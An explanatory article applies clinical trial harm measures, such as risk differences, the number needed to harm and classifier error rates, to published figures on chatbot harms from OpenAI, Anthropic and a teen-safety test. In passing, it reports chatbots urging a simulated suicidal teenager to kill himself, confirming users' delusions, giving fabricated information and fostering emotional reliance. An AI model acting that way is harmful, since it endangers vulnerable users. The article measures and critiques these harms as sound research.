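# Using clinical trial harm metrics to report the effects of AI systems on their users

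## How clinical trials report harm, and what is being proposed for AI

Clinical trial harm metrics are figures medical researchers use to report how often a treatment hurts people and how much of that harm the treatment added. The main ones are the absolute risk difference and the number needed to harm, both calculated by comparing people who got the treatment with people who did not. Medical researchers also publish their plans before they see any data, and once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers continue to report problems to regulators. Since 2025, some psychiatrists and AI specialists have asked for similar measures and practices for artificial intelligence, especially for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which many people use for company or emotional support as well as for work.

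### A trial of 2,000 people

An invented example can introduce the basic terms. Suppose a company has developed a pill for migraine, and researchers suspect that it makes some people faint. They recruit 2,000 people with migraine, and a computer randomly assigns 1,000 to the new pill and 1,000 to a dummy pill that looks the same. Before starting, the researchers write down what will count as a faint, such as a loss of consciousness that somebody else saw, as opposed to dizziness. They then follow everyone for six months and ask every participant the same question about fainting at each monthly visit.

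The harm table at the end is short:

| | New pill | Dummy pill |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who fainted within six months | 30 | 20 |
| Absolute risk | 3% | 2% |

The *exposure* is the contact with a product whose effect researchers are studying. Here it is six months on the pill, and for an AI product it might be a month of using a chatbot. The people on the dummy pill are the *comparison group*, and their outcomes show what would have happened without the exposure. Their 2% risk of fainting is the *baseline risk*, which is above zero because some people with migraine faint whatever they take.

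Three further figures follow from the two percentages:

- The *relative risk* is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5.
- The *absolute risk difference* is 3% minus 2%, or 1 percentage point.
- The *number needed to harm* (NNH) is 1 divided by that difference: 1 / 0.01 = 100.

An NNH of 100 means that, on average, one extra person faints for every 100 who take the pill for six months. Three of those 100 people will faint, but two would have fainted without the pill.

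A newspaper could accurately report this trial as "pill raises risk of fainting by 50%" or as "pill makes one person in a hundred faint". *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the checklist many medical journals endorse, recommends that researchers give both the absolute and the relative figure for any outcome that either happens or does not. The relative risk would still be 1.5 if the pill raised the number of people who fainted from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, but the NNH would then be 100,000.

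Assigning people at random prevents *confounding*, the distortion that arises when exposed people already differed from the others in ways that affect the outcome. The researchers could have saved money by comparing patients whose doctors had already prescribed the pill with patients whose doctors had not, but doctors tend to try a new drug on people for whom the old ones failed. The pill group would then contain more people with severe migraine, who might faint more often on any pill or none. Confounding can also affect studies of chatbots. Someone who is lonely and sleeping badly may spend more nights talking to a chatbot, and may also be more likely to become depressed, with or without the chatbot. Under random assignment, people's characteristics don't influence which group they are put in. The two groups can still differ, but as Hopewell and colleagues point out, any difference is then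 due to chance rather than bias.

In this example, the ten extra faints among 1,000 people could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer faints to 2.4 points more, so the pill might cause no fainting, or it might cause more than twice the 1-point increase in the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, the researchers would have needed about 3,800 people in each group.

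The trial also doesn't show which of the faints the pill caused. An *adverse event* is any harmful occurrence during or after an exposure, whatever the cause, so all 50 faints count, including the 20 on the dummy pill. An *adverse reaction* is an adverse event that somebody judges the exposure to have caused, or at least plausibly caused. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) similarly uses both terms for untoward medical occurrences but presumes causation only for adverse reactions. In the invented trial, the best estimate is that about ten of the 30 faints on the new pill were reactions, but nobody can say which ten. A doctor could make a judgement about a single patient, for instance if the faints began with the first dose and stopped when the patient gave up the pill. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review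 of 184 drug trials in which 89% of the published reports did not say who had decided whether the drug had caused the adverse events.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Fainting is fairly common in the example. Many of the harms people most fear from a medicine are much rarer, and trials are bad at finding them. Hopewell and colleagues say that trials usually have too few participants, and follow them for too short a time, to estimate harms adequately.

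In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted how many people had received at least one dose of each before approval. The median was 333 people for the 176 "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases, and 1,787 for the other 322. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has about a one in six chance of appearing even once among 1,787 people, and a single case would probably look like a coincidence. If a million people later take the medicine, about 100 will suffer the harm.

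Reports made after approval are meant to catch those 100. A doctor sees a patient with sudden liver failure, notices the new drug on the patient's chart and tells the regulator. When similar reports accumulate, the regulator has a *safety signal*, a pattern that suggests a new harm and warrants investigation but doesn't prove a cause. These reports have no comparison group, and usually nobody knows what share of cases doctors report, so researchers can use them to decide what to investigate but not to calculate a risk of 3% or an NNH of 100. Medicine has also come to rely more on monitoring after approval. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people studied before approval fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 on, and that 82% of the medicines had extra safety monitoring planned when regulators approved them.

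### The calls for something similar in AI

A general-purpose chatbot can reach millions of people without first going through a clinical trial, and most people who want medical-style reporting for AI start from the fact that nobody is collecting cases of harm after release either. Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and a student co-author, Ramos, made this complaint in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, published in Psychiatric Times in August 2025 ("iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment). They accused technology companies of failing to monitor their products carefully for harm or report it openly. Their model is the American drug approval system, which includes laboratory work, randomized trials, expert review and monitoring after approval. They want chatbots to undergo stress tests before release, followed by continuous surveillance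 and public reporting of all adverse effects, with a regulatory agency to enforce the standards.

Frances and Ramos's evidence is weaker than their tone suggests. They searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025, and gathered accounts of suicide, delusions, self-harm, eating disorders and sexual harassment involving about 30 chatbots. They call the result "necessarily anecdotal" and attribute this to the absence of systematic monitoring. The shorter print version, *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (Psychiatric Times, October 2025), repeats the claim that such monitoring is absent but qualifies it with "to our knowledge".

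The collection also mixes two kinds of evidence that a trial would keep separate. Some cases are people who were harmed, while others are tests, such as one in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy and several chatbots urged him to kill himself. The chatbots' responses are alarming, but the psychiatrist was never at risk, so a trial would not count this as an adverse event. It is more like a laboratory test for toxicity.

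In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter attributes the lack of data on chatbot harms to the lack of a legal duty to report them. The UK and many other countries legally require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices. As of April 2026, Reiter knew of no comparable rule for chatbots. What users report to a chatbot company goes only to that company, which treats it as commercially sensitive. Volunteers run public collections of cases, including the Human Line Project and the AI Incident Database, but most people have never heard of them, so they don't submit cases. Reiter would like governments to require vendors to report safety problems and to make reporting easy for users, perhaps by extending existing product safety systems.

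Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, proposed that AI companies regularly report on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, much as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other kinds of safety data. He made the proposal in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in mid-October 2025 that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults, and Adler wanted to see proof. The essay came out on 28 October, a day after OpenAI published its first estimates, including that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Adler welcomed the figures as a small step but objected that OpenAI had released them "without comparison to rates from the past few months" (the original wording, as quoted by Deepfake Watch),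 so readers could not tell whether anything had improved. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Casey Newton similarly hoped for updated data within six months or a year.

Earlier rates would help, but they are not a comparison group. If the share of users with signs of psychosis fell from one quarter to the next, the new safeguards might be working, but it is also possible that several million users with more ordinary habits had joined or that the company had changed its method of detection. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. In the invented trial, this would be like filling in the column for the new pill every quarter and leaving the other column blank. Quarterly reports may well be enough for Adler's purpose, which is to hold companies to account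 in public. Another weakness is that the companies would count the cases themselves. Irina Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier post in which Adler conceded that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

Clinicians could do some of the counting instead. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (*JMIR Mental Health*), Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual safety tests cover too little of a conversation. Most grade a chatbot's reply after one or a few messages, whereas the spirals that worry psychiatrists can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. No one can reliably judge a person's state of mind from a transcript either, because two users may write much the same words when one is settled and the other is close to a crisis.

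So they propose a surveillance system with three parts. Clinicians would file brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes, consenting patients would donate their transcripts, and researchers would ideally link both to health records, which show hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They say this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". A denominator is the total number of people, conversations or hours of use in which the events were counted.

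Clinicians' reports may not be enough to calculate a risk, which requires knowing how many people use the chatbot. Clinicians see the people who fall ill and seek help, but not the far larger number who use the same chatbot and stay well. Reiter's favourite example has the same gap. Olsen and colleagues searched Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and, by Reiter's account, found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, among fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. That percentage is based on all the service's psychiatric patients, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. The search could also find a case only if a clinician had mentioned the chatbot in the notes.

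Morrin and colleagues have a plan that would provide a proper comparison. They would recruit volunteers from the patients in their system for supervised experiments on different chatbot settings, such as more and less flattering versions, or different ways of ending a conversation that has turned dangerous. These experiments would effectively be trials, but they are meant to be low-risk, so they will not measure suicides. Trials of chatbots with real patients are still scarce. Reiter found that most researchers use volunteers who pretend to be ill. One exception Reiter singles out is a study in which 100 patients used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment while physicians watched. The physicians stopped no sessions and intervened in three to give a correction or extra safety information. This is encouraging, but 100 people is a very small group in which to look for rare harms.

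Another question is what people would be doing without a chatbot. Frances and Ramos allow that chatbots make excellent supportive therapists for people with everyday stress. Reiter thinks that someone who switches from TikTok to ChatGPT for health information is probably safer as a result. If so, the harm a chatbot adds depends on whether people in the comparison group are scrolling through TikTok, seeing a doctor or getting no help at all.

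*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) favors environmental epidemiology, which studies exposures such as air pollution, over drug research as a model, because AI also affects people who have never chosen to use it.

Different tools from medicine may suit different AI harms. If a month of heavy chatbot use disturbs people's sleep, a trial not much bigger than the invented one might show it, and researchers could report an NNH. The same trial would probably contain no suicides. Doctors and families would report some, but their reports could not show how many would have happened without the chatbot.

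## Counting harmful events among AI users

A chatbot company can search its stored conversations for signs of trouble instead of waiting for doctors or families to send in reports. OpenAI did this for the estimates it published in October 2025. The search gives a percentage with a known denominator, but the meaning of that percentage depends on how the company arrived at it.

### From chat logs to a percentage

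The company starts with a *case definition*, the written rule that decides whether something counts as an event. The migraine trial needed one to distinguish faints from dizziness. A rule for suicidal planning in chat logs has to account for a novelist whose character is planning suicide, a nurse who asks about overdoses for work, and a teenager who says her homework makes her want to die. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so an automated *classifier*, often a language model with the definition in its instructions, applies the rule. People with relevant training then read a sample of conversations and check whether they agree with the classifier. The company then divides the number of flagged users, conversations or messages by the corresponding total.

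OpenAI calls its case definitions "taxonomies" and had outside mental health experts review them. It published two sets of shares:

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including thoughts) |
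| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users showed more than one kind of sign, so the share of weekly users in at least one row is between 0.15% and 0.37%. The suicide row uses a narrow case definition for users and a broader one for messages. Under the broader definition, the share of users would presumably be above 0.15%.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. ABC7 News reported the larger number under the headline *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That wording broadens the case definition to include people OpenAI was not trying to count, such as a bereaved brother or a student writing a sociology essay about suicide.

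In clinical terms these cases are at most adverse events, which need not be caused by the treatment. A person who shows signs of mania in a conversation may have been manic before opening the app, and people already thinking about suicide may turn to ChatGPT because it is available at 3 a.m. OpenAI notes that distress exists in every society, so any large group of users will have some conversations that show it. Some cases may not even qualify as adverse events, because a classifier works only from text and possible signs of psychosis are not a diagnosis.

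Nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it, so the product plays some part in every true case of attachment, but the attachment may not harm the person. OpenAI tries to build harm into its definition by looking for attachment that comes at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI's post contains less about the human check. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, in a comparison of newer and older models. This figure doesn't measure agreement about which users were unwell. It also isn't especially high, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The post doesn't report how often a clinician would agree with the classifier that a user shows signs of psychosis.

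### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves unflagged. Take an invented classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%, which means that it wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000. Suppose that 0.03% of users really do show signs of psychosis. Among a million users, the classifier would then produce roughly these results:

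| | Users with signs | Users without signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 500 | 740 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 999,200 | 999,260 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

The company would measure a rate of 0.074%, about two and a half times the true rate, and only about a third of the flagged users would be real cases. OpenAI similarly notes in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases.

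A company that knows both error rates can work backwards. The flagged rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of unaffected users times one minus the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00074 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.00024 / 0.7995, which gives the original 0.03%.

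For rare events, the estimated true rate depends heavily on specificity. With 0.074% of users flagged, a specificity of 99.99% gives an estimate of 0.08%, while 99.93% gives 0.005%, sixteen times lower. At 99.92% the formula gives a negative rate, so the assumed specificity is probably too low. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 80% to 60% only raises the estimate from 0.03% to 0.04%.

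Specificity is hard to measure this precisely. Suppose clinicians read the logs of 10,000 unaffected users and find that the classifier wrongly flagged five of them. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity would run from about 99.88% to 99.98%, and the true rate of harmful events could then be anything from zero to about 0.07%.

Having clinicians read only flagged users' logs is cheaper. If they read the logs of 300 flagged users and judge 97 to be real cases, the company knows that about a third of its flags are right, give or take five percentage points. This accounts for false positives but not missed cases. The table shows 60 missed cases among 999,260 unflagged users, so a clinician would have to read about 17,000 unflagged users' logs to find one.

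OpenAI's post doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, or whether the company corrected the 0.07% for false negatives or false positives. The true share could be higher or lower.

### Planting cases to see what the system misses

Testers can create test cases instead of searching for missed ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, did this with ChatGPT for Teens, the version for under-18s that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to receive an alert about certain dangerous conversations, including ones about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

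The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes testers who opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and posed as four invented teenagers. One was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, and another was a 16-year-old who was hiding that she made herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were all explicit, but no parent account received an alert.

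OpenAI objected that the alerts only start working some hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which carried a Reuters story, a spokesperson suggested that most of the testing may have finished before then. The institute replied that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough, but not others. The strength of the result therefore depends on how many accounts had working alerts. Zero alerts from 12 such accounts would mean that the system probably catches no more than about a quarter of conversations like these. Zero from three would be compatible with a system that catches 70%.

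Alerts did arrive on two older accounts that the testers had used for weeks. On one of them, the testers sent 450 prompts after the August launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. Two alerts came, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Two alerts for 251 prompts is a detection rate of under 1%. But a parent doesn't need an alert for every prompt, and counted by topic, the system detected both suicide or self-harm and disordered eating. On the other account, before the launch, two alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, which is much less useful to a parent.

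The institute infers that alerts depend on how much troubling history an account has built up, rather than on how serious a message is. This may be right, but the older accounts were paid and the new ones were free. That difference, or the large gap in account age, could also explain the pattern.

The test also can't supply the missing sensitivity for OpenAI's 0.07%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the alerts as being for "limited high-risk situations". A false alarm to a parent can do damage, so the company has reason to set a higher bar for an alert than for a statistic. That part of the test also couldn't reveal false alarms, because every conversation on the new accounts contained a crisis.

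OpenAI could settle much of this from its own records. When ChatGPT for Teens came out, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI's response to the later test included a different kind of evidence. The company said its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the testing period, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). An increase could mean that ChatGPT had become better at recognizing a crisis, that more teenagers were in crisis, or that more teenagers were using ChatGPT. It is also compatible with the institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals its experts thought necessary.

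On 7 October 2026, the day the institute published its test, OpenAI released its first report on teenage users. According to Geo News, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures are useful measures of exposure rather than harm, but the average can hide heavy use by a few. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the overall average. OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those teenagers would have stopped without the reminder.

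### Messages, conversations, weeks and years

In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) use a forecast of a 40% chance of rain to show that a probability has no clear meaning until someone defines the event. The forecast is ambiguous until the forecaster explains what would count as rain, and over what area and time. They also worry that companies allowed to choose how they measure risk could pick a method that makes their products look safer. Companies could do this in many ways through their choice of denominator.

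Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and each conversation contains five messages from the user. One person writes ten messages about suicide across two of their conversations. The rate is 0.1% per user-week (one user in 1,000), 0.02% per conversation (two in 10,000) and 0.02% per message (ten in 50,000). If the same person had put everything into a single message, the rate per message would be 0.002%, but the rate per user-week would still be 0.1%.

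OpenAI's numbers differ in the same way. The share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with such signs. If affected users write about as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows a sign, and if they write more, the fraction is smaller. The same division wouldn't work for suicide, because the user and message figures use different case definitions.

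Classifier errors also accumulate when a company counts every user with at least one flagged message. If a classifier checks each message separately and wrongly flags one in 10,000, a user who sends 50 messages a week has about a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag that week. That is seven times OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. A company that counts users this way needs a classifier with an extremely low false-positive rate, or a rule that requires more than one flagged message. Otherwise, its heaviest users will appear the most unwell partly because they send more messages.

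Multiplying a weekly rate by 52 gives the yearly rate only if different people are affected each week. Among 10,000 regular users, 0.07% is seven people a week. If they are the same seven all year, the yearly share is still 0.07%. If seven new people show signs every week, it rises to 3.6%, or 364 people. The yearly share is probably in between, since some people have a single short episode and others are ill for months, but a weekly figure doesn't show how many there are of each. People also join and leave during the year. OpenAI could count the distinct accounts it flagged over 12 months, but false positives would be a bigger problem there. With the invented classifier from the table, if the same 0.03% of users were ill all year and the errors fell on people at random each week, the company would have wrongly flagged about 2.6% of users by the end of the year. In practice the errors would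 be less random, because the novelist with the suicidal character would probably set off the classifier week after week.

It is also hard to decide who belongs in the denominator. ChatGPT for Teens covers accounts that OpenAI knows or believes belong to teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered some accounts as 19-year-olds, then told ChatGPT repeatedly over many days that the user was 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate an age. Teenagers who claim to be adults could be missing from statistics about teenagers, and they may well differ from those who give their real age.

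Some of OpenAI's later publications give no rates to compare with those of October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it gives no new shares of users or messages. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026. It doesn't compare this count with the number of users or uploads, so if the next count is higher, readers will not know whether there was more abuse, more use or better detection.

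### Anthropic's count of conversations

Anthropic has published a figure for its chatbot, Claude, that is close to OpenAI's 0.07% but measures something else. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for what it calls disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The most common severe form, "reality distortion potential", appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

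OpenAI's case definition for psychosis and mania concerns the user's state of mind, whereas Anthropic's definition of reality distortion potential mainly concerns what Claude writes. The potential is severe if Claude confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information. A user with delusions whom Claude steers towards a doctor would therefore count in OpenAI's kind of statistic but not in Anthropic's, while a mentally well user who receives fabricated information could count only in Anthropic's. OpenAI's denominator is the number of users in a week, and Anthropic's is the number of conversations.

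One classifier, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second, the larger Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form of distortion. For moderate and severe cases, it also checked for evidence that the distortion had happened, such as signs that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

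| Form of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | at least 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01–0.1% | at least 0.53% | none found |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | at least 0.88% | 0.018% |

(The moderate-or-severe column is a minimum, calculated from the number of conversations in the paper's more detailed analysis.)

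Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do after closing the app. They think their figures for distortion that actually happened are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false positives would raise the figures. The confidence interval around the 0.048% figure (0.045% to 0.052%) accounts for sampling error but not classifier errors.

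Those mistakes could be important. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating, which is good for a first pass. The larger model came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test for a statistic that counts only severe ratings. If a person rates a conversation as moderate and the model rates it as severe, the model passes the test but adds a false positive to the 0.076%. There were at least five moderate cases of reality distortion for every severe one, so if the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total. The researchers advise against treating their results as "high-precision estimates".

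The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers switched to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations stayed the same.

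A similar shift may have affected the paper's trend data. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the rate of moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subjects cannot fully explain the increase. But as Claude improved, people may have sent fewer complaints about basic failures, so that worrying conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not distinguish this explanation from several others, including that users had become more willing to reveal their problems.

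Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. They examined each conversation in isolation, so the number of people involved is unknown. It could be 76,000 people with one such conversation each, or a much smaller group who have several a day.

### How rare is "extremely rare"?

OpenAI describes conversations that raise safety concerns, such as those involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, as "extremely rare". Drug labels in Europe and many other places avoid leaving such words to the manufacturer's taste. They use standard classes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), each with a fixed range:

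| CIOMS class | Share of patients with the reaction | OpenAI figures in the same numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | Weekly users: suicidal planning or intent (0.15%), attachment (0.15%) |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | Weekly users: psychosis or mania (0.07%). Messages: all three categories (0.01–0.05%) |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% | |

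On this scale, everything OpenAI reported would be too frequent to count as "very rare", and suicidal planning among weekly users would be "uncommon". OpenAI's phrase refers to conversations, and the post gives no percentage for those.

However, the comparison is only numerical. The CIOMS classes describe the share of patients affected, usually over a whole course of treatment, so the share of messages doesn't belong in the table, just as the share of tablets wouldn't. Weekly users are more comparable to patients, but counting over a longer period would include more affected users and might move a figure into a higher frequency class.

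The frequency classes describe adverse reactions rather than adverse events. If a label for ChatGPT listed psychosis or mania as "rare", readers would understand that ChatGPT causes it in one to ten of every 10,000 users. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% would be the same whether ChatGPT caused all of those cases or none of them.

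## Absolute risk differences and the need for a comparison group

The percentages from OpenAI and Anthropic show how often troubling conversations occur. To find out how many cases a chatbot adds, researchers have to subtract the baseline risk from the risk among its users.

Both risks come from samples, so the difference has a margin of error. The standard 95% confidence interval is:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

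Here p₁ is the risk among the n₁ exposed people, and p₀ is the risk among the n₀ people in the comparison group. For the migraine pill, the square root is √[0.03 × 0.97/1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1,000], or about 0.007. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points on either side of the 1-point difference, so the range is the earlier −0.4 to 2.4 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

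A relative figure doesn't show the size of the absolute difference. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, reported on a test of how chatbots answer messages that contain signs of psychosis. That headline would fit inappropriate response rates of 2.6% versus 0.1%, or 78% versus 3%. It also omits the comparison group, which could be the paid version, another chatbot, or the free version's replies to ordinary messages.

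### OpenAI's August and October models

The OpenAI post with the 0.07% estimate also compared two versions of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT. One dated from 15 August 2025 and the other from 3 October. An automated grader checked each version's replies in three sets of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations. OpenAI reported the share of replies that complied with its guidelines, from which the other columns follow:

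| Test conversations | Compliant replies | Failures | Absolute difference in failures | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 27% → 92% | 73% → 8% | 65 points | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 23% → 9% | 14 points | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% → 97% | 50% → 3% | 47 points | 94% |

The relative reduction for self-harm, shown in the last column, is about two-thirds the size of the others. The absolute reduction is less than a third the size, because the August model already handled most of those conversations acceptably. Relative figures also depend on which outcome is counted. On the self-harm test, failures fell by 61% and compliant replies rose by only 18%, although both changes equal 14 percentage points.

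With 1,000 conversations per test, the margin of error on each difference is only about three points. The choice of conversations matters much more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the mental health and emotional reliance tests were built around cases the company's existing models were not yet handling well, which gives a new model an advantage. If two models each fail in 10% of all conversations, but mostly different ones, a test built entirely from the first model's failures will give the first model a score of 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model passed some of the cases, but it could still explain part of the improvement. Similarly, a doctor who enrols patients on their worst day will see many of them improve on any treatment.

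The addendum also has results for two self-harm tests that OpenAI was already using. Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on one and from 19.5% to 11.0% on the other. Both improvements are smaller than the 14 points in the table.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the October model with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians found that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired replies about mental health, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. OpenAI published only these relative reductions, so the 39% reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 80% of replies to 49%, or from 10% to 6%.

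The same problem affects the results from real conversations, which matter most. OpenAI estimated that failures had fallen by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It warns that error rates on its hard tests don't represent ordinary use, so readers can't use the table's rates as the missing baseline. If 20% of replies in real conversations about suicide used to fail, a 65% reduction would lower the rate by 13 percentage points, to 7%, but if 1% used to fail, it would lower the rate by only about 0.65 points.

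Even with those rates, nobody could calculate how many users the update protected. A failure here is a reply that breaks OpenAI's guidelines, and nobody checked what happened to the person who received it. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate outcome. Lower cholesterol is a surrogate for fewer heart attacks, but some drugs have lowered cholesterol without reducing heart attacks. To calculate how many users the update protected, OpenAI would need to know how many users received a bad reply, and how much more often they came to harm than similar users who received a good one.

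### Choosing a comparison group

An older model is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether an update helped. A parent deciding whether a child should use ChatGPT at all needs a comparison with people who don't use chatbots, because a new model can be safer than its predecessor and still be worse than not using a chatbot. A school choosing between two products needs a comparison between those products, and someone with a rash may want to know whether a chatbot is better or worse than an ordinary web search.

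Most randomized trials so far compare groups that all use a chatbot, but in different ways. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth, the comparison group, talked about a hobby. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

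Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 (95% interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Averages can hide a few people who get much worse, so the researchers also looked for individuals whose depression or anxiety had worsened. They measured each with a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, and counted people whose score rose from below 3, the usual threshold for concern, to 3 or above, and people whose score rose by at least 2.

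Around 6–8% of participants in each group got worse by these measures, whether they had asked ChatGPT for advice or chatted about gardening or football. Many people's moods change over three weeks, and some will cross any threshold. Without a comparison group, the result could have been reported as one in 14 people developing symptoms after asking ChatGPT for advice.

Finding no difference between the groups also doesn't rule out harm. The hobby group had about 240 people at follow-up, and the advice groups had about 1,950 in total. If 7% of each got worse, the risk difference would be zero, with a 95% margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Discussing a personal problem could therefore have harmed an extra three people in every hundred without the trial detecting it.

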